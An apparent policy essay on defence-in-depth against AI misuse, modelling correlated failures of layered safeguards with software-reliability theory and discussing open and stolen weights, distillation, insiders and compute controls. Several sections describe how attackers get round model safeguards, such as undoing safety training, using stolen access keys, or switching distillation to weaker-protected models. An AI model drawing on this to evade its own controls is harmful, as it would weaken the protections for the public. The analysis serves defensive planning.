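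If the gating fails, the hospital loses $10 million a year instead of the $5 million it would have lost with the upgrade, and so does every other hospital that made the same calculation. In this example, the upgrade is worth buying if there is more than about an 11% chance that gating will be out of action in a given year. A hospital that assumes the restriction is permanent will underinvest, as will one that ignores the damage to patients and neighbouring hospitals.

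Restricting a model can also lead potential victims to prepare rather than relax. According to Anthropic, Project Glasswing prompted many outside organisations to look for flaws in their own code with models already on sale. The company has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible, because potential victims can take a restriction imposed on safety grounds as evidence that the danger is real. Whether they relax or prepare probably depends on how long they expect the restriction to last.

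### Three views on where to put the weight

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse should sit outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show the model whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can see who sends the message and to how many people. They also think that keeping AI in a few hands makes society more fragile, because it creates single points of failure and depends on restrictions that are hard to enforce. They prefer a policy of resilience, in which defenders use the same AI tools as attackers.

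An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes many of the pair's criticisms as compelling, although it aims to organise the debate rather than settle it. It compares a narrow focus on AI models with the rebuilding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, when the authorities spent $14.5 billion on a flood control system. The broken levee was only one cause of the nearly 1,400 deaths, and weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed. The comparison is a reason to look beyond the model, but not to neglect protections on the model itself. The same criticism would apply to a government that put all its money into one kind of hardening.

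Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reaches a similar position under the name "defensive acceleration". He proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as air filtration and vaccines against disease or more secure software against hackers, without giving a central authority control over everyone's technology. In a 2025 follow-up, he also considered cutting the world's available computing power for a year or two at a critical moment to give people more time to prepare. Even a strong supporter of hardening may therefore want a restriction when hardening is too slow.

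The Glasswing figures cast doubt on the view that hardening can provide most of the protection. Defenders had a head start and a better tool, yet the backlog in open-source software still grew. Firefox did better because its developer had staff and control over its own code, and it fixed in a month what had recently taken more than a year. The remedy might therefore be to pay maintainers instead of withholding models. Money can speed up fixes in software like this, but it does less for old equipment that nobody can easily update.

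Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put restrictions first in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track the material for nuclear weapons, and developers to protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into their models. Their argument is strongest where attack outpaces defence. A pathogen can spread in weeks, while developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, and operators of critical infrastructure are often slow to replace vulnerable systems. Relying on hardening in such cases means accepting the damage done before the hardening measures are ready.

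One objection to access restrictions is that they also keep AI from defenders. Anthropic partly addressed this by letting verified security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards against cyber misuse, but that requires a reliable way to tell defenders from attackers. Another objection is that nobody knows in advance whether a new capability will favour attackers or defenders. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* makes this point about cyber capabilities and calls the dispute over release and restriction largely ideological because evidence is lacking.

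Much of the disagreement is about which of the two miss rates can be lowered. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the miss rate of restrictions to stay high, in which case hardening removes the most risk. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the miss rate of hardening to stay high for some kinds of attack, in which case restrictions remove the most risk. Both views could be right, the first about software that its owner can patch overnight and the second about a new pathogen.

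That leaves room for the view that both are necessary. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares the two approaches with cutting carbon emissions and building flood defences, and Bernardi and colleagues make the same case at greater length. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes that developers publish a model's weights only as far as they can demonstrate safety, while governments invest in readiness. Stated so generally, this view gives little guidance on how to divide a budget. It is more useful as a sequence in which developers restrict a capability, defenders prepare, and developers relax the restriction once preparations reach an agreed level.

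Someone would have to measure that level of resilience. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring it country by country, with indicators such as how quickly people install software patches and how large the medical stockpiles are. The results would be weighed alongside tests of the AI model itself. In a trial on Australia, they found gaps, including in the screening of chemical and biological purchases. They did not attempt an overall score, and they found it hard to judge whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no agreed standard or comparable figures for other countries.

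## Attackers who differ in skill

A single score for a layer, such as a country's readiness score or a classifier's miss rate, averages over attackers of very different ability. A classifier that misses 9% of all attackers may miss most of the experts and hardly any of the beginners. If the same experts also tend to get past the next layer, the two layers fail together, even if they share no staff, software or suppliers and neither affects how the other works.

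### Two groups of attackers

Suppose 95% of attackers are unskilled and get past any given layer 5% of the time, while the other 5% are skilled and get past it 80% of the time (all invented figures, as in the other worked examples below). For any one attacker the layers fail independently, so an unskilled attacker who gets lucky at the first layer has no better chance than before at the second. Each layer's average miss rate is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0875, or 8.75%. Multiplying the averages predicts a joint miss rate of 0.8% for two layers and 0.07% for three. To get the correct figures, one has to calculate each group separately and add the results:

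- two layers: 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.8² = 0.034, or 3.4%
- three layers: 0.95 × 0.05³ + 0.05 × 0.8³ = 0.026, or 2.6%

| Of 10,000 attackers | Unskilled | Skilled | Total | Total predicted by multiplying averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pass layer 1 | 475 | 400 | 875 | 875 |
| Pass layer 2 | 24 | 320 | 344 | 77 |
| Pass layer 3 | 1 | 256 | 257 | 7 |

The first layer stops most unskilled attackers but few skilled ones, so a larger share of those who reach the second layer are skilled. Skilled attackers make up 5% of those who reach the first layer, 46% at the second and 93% at the third. The second layer therefore misses 39% of the attackers it faces and the third misses 75%, although either would miss only 8.75% if it faced every attacker. The effective number of layers, meaning the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss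 rate, is about one and a half.

Lohn's single dependence factor does not capture this pattern, because it would have to be 4.5 for the second layer and 8.5 for the third. Estimating the factor from the first two layers and applying it to the third would predict a joint miss rate of 1.4%, about half the true figure.

Adding more layers of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate slowly, because almost all the attackers who get past the third layer are skilled, and each new layer stops only a fifth of them. Getting the rate below 0.1% takes 18 layers, compared with the three we would expect from multiplying the average miss rates.

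The mix of attackers also affects which improvement is best. Suppose a designer with two layers can either halve unskilled attackers' chance of passing each layer, from 5% to 2.5%, or halve skilled attackers' chance, from 80% to 40%. The second improvement is better because it lowers the joint miss rate to 1.0%, while the first leaves it at 3.3%. But a designer who tested one layer at a time against all attackers would wrongly choose the first, because it lowers each layer's miss rate from 8.75% to 6.4%, slightly more than the second, which lowers it to 6.75%.

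### The variance of difficulty

Software engineers worked out the general rule in the 1980s. They wanted more reliable programs for aircraft and nuclear reactors than any single team could write. One proposal was to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions at once and use the majority's answer. Its advocates assumed that the programs would fail independently if the teams did not communicate.

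Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow. In their model, the difficulty of an input is the proportion of all the programs teams might write for the job that would fail on it. The same model describes safeguards if attacks take the place of inputs and layers take the place of programs. The difficulty of an attack is then the chance that a layer misses it.

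If an attack has difficulty d, and two layers miss it independently, both miss it with probability d². The joint miss rate over all attacks is therefore the average of d². By definition, the variance of d is the average of d² minus the square of the average, so

joint miss rate of two layers = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

In the two-group example, this is 0.0077 + 0.0267 = 0.0344. The first term is the prediction from multiplying the averages, and the second, the variance, is the error in that prediction. A variance is never negative, so in this model multiplying always underestimates the joint miss rate unless every attack is equally difficult. For three layers, the joint miss rate is the average of d³, which depends on the whole distribution of difficulty, not just its average and variance.

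Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, each has a 60% chance. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, not the 25% expected from multiplying the overall chances. Although the coins do not influence each other, seeing one land tails makes it more likely that the second condition applies, just as an attacker's success at the first layer makes it more likely that the attacker is skilled.

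The problem remains even when the average miss rate is low. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs never cause any program to fail. A program chosen at random fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on 0.37%, more than a hundred times as often, because all the failures occur on a few hard inputs. Adding the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

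Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a majority vote would need to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. They assumed that a single version fails on two inputs in 10,000 on average, and that no input defeats more than a tenth of programs. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but it takes 17 with the spread of difficulty they considered reasonable. They had no data on the actual spread, so the calculation shows how large the error from assuming independence could be, and experiments would have to measure its size in practice.

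### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, ran that experiment. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

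Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, they would have failed together on only about 126 tests. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

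Multiplying failure rates can badly underestimate how often two programs fail together. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 of the million tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed on 936. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one. In fact, the Irvine program failed on all 323 of the tests that the Virginia program failed, so using it as a backup would have gained nothing. Many other pairs never failed together.

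About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. These shared mistakes did not come from the specification or from students copying each other. Several programmers, for example, checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, but remembered only one of the two angles that indicate a straight line. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

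Knight and Leveson expected critics to object that students are not professional programmers. They replied that the student with the most experience of this kind of software had made several of the same mistakes as the others. They also expected the objection that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and replied that this was realistic because cost would lead most projects to duplicate only small, critical parts of a system. A third expected objection was that a million random tests do not resemble real use. They answered that if unusual events occur every ten minutes, a million of them represent about twenty years of operation. They accepted that the result might not extend to other programs. The controversy continued, and they published another reply in 1990. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with AI models writing the programs.

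A better objection is that many people cited the result as a reason not to use separately written programs at all, a reading that Littlewood and colleagues consider incomplete. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in groups of three and took the majority's answer, the groups were about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some groups were worse than some single programs. Similarly, the second layer in the two-group example is well worth having because it lowers the miss rate from 8.75% to 3.4%, although it would be a mistake to claim the 0.8% expected if the layers were independent.

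### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats both layers as random picks from the same pool, so an attack that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. That describes two classifiers made in much the same way better than it describes a classifier and a DNA supplier's check on its customers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For two layers A and B, the formula becomes

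joint miss rate = (average miss rate of A) × (average miss rate of B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If the covariance is negative, the layers together miss fewer attacks than independent layers would, which makes them a superadditive defence.

Suppose half of all attackers are good with computers but clumsy in a laboratory, and the other half are trained biologists who know little about AI safeguards. Model gating misses 40% of the computer experts and 10% of the biologists. Checks by laboratory suppliers miss 10% of the computer experts and 40% of the biologists. Each layer misses 25% of attackers on average, so the two together would miss 6.25% if they were independent across all attackers. But the joint miss rate is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%, because every attacker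 faces one layer that misses 40% of their group and another that misses 10%.

The best layer to add may therefore be one that misses more attackers when tested alone. If the defenders added a second gating check that missed 36% of the computer experts and 8% of the biologists, its average miss rate would be 22%, lower than the supplier checks' 25%. But the two gating checks together would miss 7.6% of attackers, almost twice as many as gating and supplier checks together. Littlewood and colleagues warn, however, that a second method may be so much worse than the first that using the first twice is safer, and that developers seldom have the figures they would need to choose.

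They also doubt that anyone can count on a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated it for two sets of experimental programs. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's set and negative for the other, which Littlewood and colleagues call a rather contrived case. These calculations required dozens of programs written for the same job, more than any real project has. A more modest result is easier to rely on. If two methods are equally good on average, a pair that combines them should do at least as well as a pair that uses one method twice, even when their difficulties are positively correlated.

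A small number of attackers who are good at everything can also cancel the benefit. Suppose a tenth of attackers pass each layer 80% of the time, and the rest are half computer experts and half biologists as before. Each layer now misses 30.5% of attackers. Multiplying the rates gives 9.3%, but 10% of attackers actually get through both layers. The layers still cover each other's weaknesses against nine attackers in ten, but the remaining tenth account for almost two-thirds of the successes.

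### Who can be blocked and who can be deterred

RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied this kind of thinking to biological attacks in *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (August 2026). According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the report sorts attackers into six profiles, ranging from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life sciences research is close to America's. It covers only attacks roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release.

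RAND proposes nine defences, which Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* groups by aim. Some limit access to dangerous information, some disrupt the supply of materials, some detect misuse, and some deter people from trying. The limits on information include tiered access to the most dangerous biological data, so that legitimate scientists could still use it. Detection includes pooling the warning signs that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies each see.

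The two most familiar defences, DNA screening and restrictions on data and AI tools, are weak against the same people. Steph Guerra recommends both but adds that neither is foolproof. Guerra (2026) explains in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that some attackers do not need commercial DNA and others are expert enough to do without AI. The most advanced can get around both controls, so the covariance between these two layers in Littlewood and Miller's formula is probably positive.

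Deterrence may follow the opposite pattern. ScholarPeer reports that RAND found a trade-off between blocking attackers and deterring them. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, but it mostly will not stop a state. A state is easier to deter, whereas a group driven by ideology may be easy to disrupt and hard to deter. Guerra describes two ways to deter an attack. One is to detect an outbreak early and trace an engineered pathogen to its source, so that attackers expect to be caught. The other is to contain outbreaks so quickly and publicly that attackers expect to achieve little. A fast medical response can therefore both reduce the harm from an attack and make one less likely.

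The two-group example shows how valuable this could be. Of 1,000 would-be attackers, 950 are unskilled and 50 skilled, and about 34 get past two layers. Suppose a deterrent dissuades 10% of the unskilled attackers and 80% of the skilled ones. It dissuades only 135 of the 1,000, but the number of successful attacks falls from 34 to between eight and nine, because the deterrent works best on the attackers whom the layers are least able to stop. Adding a third layer instead, one that missed 8.75% of attackers on average, would lower the number only to 26.

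This depends entirely on skilled attackers being easier to deter. If the deterrent dissuaded 10% of both groups, 31 attacks would still succeed. States may be easier to deter because they have territory and leaders that others can threaten, but a well-funded group that wanted mass death and did not fear being caught would be hard to deter. Deterrence also takes preparation. Guerra relies partly on future methods of tracing a pathogen, and ScholarPeer notes that several of the nine defences weaken if the United States acts alone and that the hardest would take more than four years to build. So far, RAND's trade-off rests on analysts' judgement about types of attacker, not on measured rates.

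### What a trial with novices can show

AI could break the link between skill and deterrence by giving ordinary people rare skills that make them harder to block but no easier to deter. This would matter even if skilled attackers remained a small minority. If they made up 10% of attackers instead of 5%, the joint miss rate of the two layers would almost double, from 3.4% to 6.6%.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models available in mid-2025. The two groups began with similarly little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale that covered techniques such as pipetting and growing cells. AI help did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

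Novices did much better with AI when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The gain was uneven. On one coding task their average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78, but on a test of long written answers about virology they did no better than people with ordinary internet access. The two studies suggest that AI helped unskilled people more with planning and analysis than with bench work. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) also describes the large amount of manual laboratory work as a barrier to making weapons. No defender created the difficulty of bench work, so it isn't a layer, but it may be one reason unskilled attackers so rarely succeed.

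The laboratory trial is good evidence against a large average effect from the models of mid-2025, but much weaker evidence against a small or rare effect. With about 75 people in each group, a trial would usually fail to detect a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10%. If AI turned one novice in 25 into a skilled attacker, a group of 75 would contain three such people on average, too few to stand out from those who would have succeeded anyway. But in the two-group example, the same rate of conversion would raise the skilled share of attackers from 5% to 8.8%, and the joint miss rate of two layers from 3.4% to 5.9%.

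AI companies have also released much more capable models since mid-2025, so the result may no longer hold even on average. The volunteers also differed from real attackers, who are self-selected and may be more persistent or less competent than people who sign up for a study.

A trial with novices also leaves out the attackers who matter most. In the two-group example, skilled attackers account for 93% of the successes against two layers. Doubling the unskilled attackers' chance of passing each layer, from 5% to 10%, would add 0.7 percentage points to the joint miss rate. Raising the skilled attackers' chance from 80% to 90% would add slightly more. To measure the skilled attackers' chance, researchers would have to test the layers against trained biologists and experienced hackers, and report those results separately from the results for beginners.

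## Open weights, theft and insiders as shared causes of failure

Even if all attackers were equally skilled, several layers could still fail together, because a single event can disable them all. Refusals, classifiers and account bans all depend on only the developer having the model. If someone publishes or steals its weights, none of the three will do much to stop anyone who has a copy.

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* divides a shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a maintenance error. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to that fault, such as shared software, staff, procedures or location. When a thief takes a model's weights, the root cause is whatever let the thief in, and the coupling factor is that all three safeguards depend on the developer controlling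 the model.

### The beta factor

Engineers usually measure this dependence with the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It is the share of a component's failures that come from shared causes:

β = rate of failures from shared causes / rate of all failures

According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model of common causes in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

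Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks (these figures are invented). If they fail independently, the joint miss rate is 0.1%. Now suppose that for one attack in twenty a single event has defeated all three layers, and that for the rest they work as before. The joint miss rate is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ = 0.051, or 5.1%

Adding more layers exposed to the same event cannot bring the joint failure rate below 5%. Halving each layer's other misses, from 10% to 5%, lowers the rate only to 5.0%, while halving the frequency of the shared event lowers it to 2.6%.

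The shared event also raises each layer's miss rate from 10% to 14.5%, so the beta factor is 0.05/0.145, or about a third. If the 10% had already included the shared event, the beta factor would be a half and the joint miss rate would still be about 5%.

Industrial equipment usually does better than this. IEC 61508 has a 37-question checklist for estimating beta, which gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the controllers in a safety system and between 1% and 10% for its sensors and valves. Even values this low raise the joint miss rate. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, a beta factor of 10% gives a joint miss rate of 1.1%, more than ten times the rate for independent layers. A beta factor of 1% gives 0.2%, about double the independent rate. Rausand and Lundteigen note that critics find the checklist's scores somewhat arbitrary, and the values for industrial equipment are not evidence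 that AI safeguards would score as well.

The standard model also assumes that a shared event defeats every component, which is wrong for the layers discussed here because publishing a model's weights does nothing to a DNA supplier's screening software. For each pair of components, *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* instead uses the share of one component's failures that come from events that also defeat the other. This share is probably high for refusals and account bans but should be much lower for refusals and DNA screening.

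A fourth layer adds much more protection if the same event does not defeat it too. Another gating check that misses 10% of attacks, and that the event also defeats, would lower the joint miss rate only from 5.1% to 5.0%. DNA screening that misses 10% of attacks, and that the event does not affect, would lower it to 0.5%, assuming screening works as well against customers who have AI help as against those who do not.

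When engineers know the particular causes, they can put each one into the model by name and keep a number such as beta for whatever is left. For AI safeguards, several of the causes are already familiar:

| Cause | Refusals | Classifiers, monitoring and bans | Control of computing power | DNA screening | Software patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes the weights | Fail | Fail | Weakens over time | Holds | Holds, with less time |
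| Thief takes the weights | Fail for the thief | Fail for the thief | Weakens over time | Holds | Holds, with less time |
| Rival copies the model from its outputs | Do not carry over | Do not carry over | Weakens | Holds | Holds, with less time |
| Thief takes a customer's access key | Hold | Classifiers hold, identity checks fail | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Insider at the AI developer | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds | Holds |
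| Insider at a DNA supplier | Hold | Hold | Holds | Fails at that supplier | Holds |

"Holds" means only that the layer still operates. It may stop fewer attacks than before if the attackers now have a better model.

### Published and stolen weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, cut off a user, fix a weak safeguard, or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these losses as permanent. The model still refuses harmful requests at first because it was trained to, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. Companies that host an open model can still monitor their own customers, but an attacker can run a private copy instead.

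Some open models refuse few requests even before anyone modifies them. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. People can also weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. The Centre for Future Generations points to research in which well-meaning users did this by training a model further on their own data.

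DNA screening is unaffected because the supplier checks the same sequence whichever model helped the customer. Patching also continues, but defenders have less time because attackers can turn published fixes into attacks before users receive them. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an offline test in which the open model GLM-5.3 used this method to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues say such work used to take considerable expertise or access to a restricted model. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, though they think better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

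Stolen weights do much the same damage as published ones, although the developer's safeguards still work against everyone else if the thief keeps the weights private. But the stolen model may be the newest one, whereas published models are usually some months behind. The developer may also not know about the theft, and would then keep counting layers that no longer protect against the most dangerous user.

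Stealing a customer's access key defeats fewer protections than stealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described criminals who had used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks do little to stop this, because the account belongs to a real customer. The model's refusals and classifiers still operate, and the developer can cancel the key once somebody notices the theft.

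### Copying a model from its outputs

A rival can reproduce much of what a model can do without its weights, by collecting a very large number of the model's answers and training its own model on them. This method, called distillation, is ordinary when a company applies it to its own models. Anthropic reports that since February 2026 it has found unauthorised distillation campaigns against Claude by seven laboratories based in China. It attributes the largest to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, and says the material helped train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

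Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to the copy, and the company that makes the copy may or may not add its own. Anthropic also found that a copied model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning ability carries over. A classifier that blocked every question about pathogens would therefore not stop the copy from becoming more useful to someone who wanted to make a pathogen.

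Copying a model takes millions of requests, so it leaves traces that theft may not. The developer can look for those requests and ban the accounts. The results so far are mixed. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group. Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) tried to collect cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

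Fable's protection worked, but the capability may have leaked anyway. If several companies sell models of similar ability, the miss rate of the least protected model is the one that matters for copying. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. Restricting a model to a few customers may therefore protect against copying as well as direct misuse, although Anthropic can only report the attempts it noticed.

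There is dispute over how much the copies matter. Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It links more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, but Moonshot says the improvement in its K3 model came from its own design work. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, adds that the next version, K3.1 Pro, improved again after American companies had tightened their defences against copying. This is decent evidence that Chinese laboratories do not depend wholly on copying, but weaker evidence that copying contributes little, because a laboratory can go on using answers it collected earlier.

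The Z.ai case connects two rows of the table. Z.ai ran its campaign to collect cyber skills shortly before releasing GLM-5.3. It then published the model with open weights, and GLM-5.3 became the strongest open model on Epoch's cyber measure. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that strength came from the copied answers. But a company that copies a model and then publishes the result removes the original developer's gating for everyone, not just for itself.

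### Insiders

An employee of an AI company with enough authority could exempt an account from the classifiers, lift a ban or copy the weights. The same people run these layers, even though the layers may look quite different from outside. Rausand and Lundteigen list both "same staff" and "same procedures" as coupling factors. In Humphreys' 1987 checklist for estimating beta, a bad rating for procedures raises the estimate more than a bad rating for anything else, including the physical separation of the components.

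An AI company's employee normally has no access to a DNA supplier's screening system or a hospital's network. Suppose 1% of attackers have a helper inside the AI company and 1% have one inside the DNA supplier (again, invented figures). If one company ran both layers and the same helper could disable both, at least 1% of attackers would get past both. If separate companies run them, and having a helper in one is independent of having a helper in the other, only one attacker in 10,000 has help in both. This is a good reason to keep some layers outside the AI developer, however well the developer runs its own.

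The first qualification is that an attacker may be able to choose the organisation, in which case one corrupt supplier that can fill the order is enough, however careful its competitors are. The second is that separate organisations often buy the same software. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They were outsiders, but an employee of such a provider could presumably reach many customers in the same way. Anyone who assumes that an AI developer and a DNA supplier fail separately ought to check whether the same company manages their logins.

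### How far behind open models are

A capability that only gated models have today will probably be in an open model within months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch's October comparison put the open model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on an index of cyber ability, which places it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), according to Mantell and Stewart in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

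AISI's own tests measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. The lag was four to seven months for models released by June 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tasks that each test one skill, where GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI regards as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

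The most recent overall figure for the lag is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Raschka's figures also show why a single number for the lag can mislead. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the model was only 64 days behind. The lag then grew by a day every day, and will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open model. The figures leave out closed models that companies have not released, so the lag behind the strongest model in any laboratory is probably larger. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on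 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions were kept private.

All of this means that a gate's miss rate rises over time. Suppose a developer gates a new model, and the gate misses 20% of attackers on the first day. Suppose also that each month there is a 2% chance that somebody steals the model or leaks it. After six months there is an 11% chance that this has happened, and the expected miss rate is

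0.89 × 0.2 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.29, or 29%

Then, after six months, a company publishes an open model that can do the same things, and the gate's miss rate rises to 100%. Averaged over the first year, the gate misses about 62% of attackers, or about 81% if the open model arrives after three months. An analyst who multiplied the first day's 20% miss rate by the miss rate of DNA screening would understate the year's joint miss rate by a factor of three or four.

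The developer will meanwhile have built a better model and gated access to it, so the newest capabilities remain restricted. But an attacker who needs only what models could do a year ago faces no gate. Gating shouldn't count as a layer of protection against that attacker, though the delay it caused may have given defenders months to prepare.

### What control of computing power adds

Someone who has a model's weights still needs chips to run it. The largest open models are far too big for an ordinary computer, so most people have to rent chips from a cloud company, which can refuse a customer or report a suspicious job. This layer still works after a model is stolen or published because it depends on access to hardware. A few governments could apply it widely. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart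 and colleagues.

It should work best against jobs that need many chips at once, such as training a new model or running thousands of copies of an agent. Small jobs are harder to notice. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost $46 in computing with GLM-5.2 and about $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, although neither model completed it. Even the $1,000 for a Firefox attack is an ordinary bill for a small business. A rule that required cloud companies to report only very large jobs would miss all of these jobs.

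Copying also weakens the control on training. Anthropic says distillation lets a laboratory acquire capabilities with a fraction of the computing power it would need to develop them on its own. A chip limit meant to keep a rival two years behind might then delay it by much less.

The last stage comes when a capable model can run on hardware that people own. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, model gating stops restricting a new capability after perhaps three to seven months, and the cloud company's check stops restricting it within about a year. From then on, a single attacker can work at home without dealing with any company that might refuse.

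Controls on computing power would still limit how many copies of the model that attacker could run. In the formula for expected harm, they would no longer do much to lower the chance that one attempt succeeds, but they could limit the number of attempts. That would help somewhat against mass fraud or large-scale hacking, but much less against someone planning one biological attack.

### Whether an open model is as dangerous as a gated one

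The 100% in the calculation above assumes that an open model with the same test score is just as useful to an attacker. People who work on cybersecurity disagree about this. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open models had nearly caught up and that it was no longer possible to keep offensive skills from malicious users. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

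Lambert accepts that open models have caught up but disputes that this is a catastrophe. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public sign of harm. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, by contrast, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

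By the end of October, after a wave of serious flaws had become public, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software. He still thought that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To exploit the Firefox flaws, for instance, an attacker also has to get people to visit a particular web page.

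The comparison with Mythos is weaker than he suggests. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index and Mythos Preview scored 165, a gap as large as the one between GLM-5.3 and models well below it. A quiet month after the release of GLM-5.3 is therefore evidence about GLM-5.3, not Mythos. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for victims to discover and report a break-in.

AISI's results suggest that open models are further behind on long attacks than on single skills. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a closed model from February until step 11 of 32, then stalled. These networks also had no defenders. But AISI did not try to maximise the open models' performance, and an attacker with the weights can train a model further for a particular task. Tests of a published model may therefore understate what an altered version can do.

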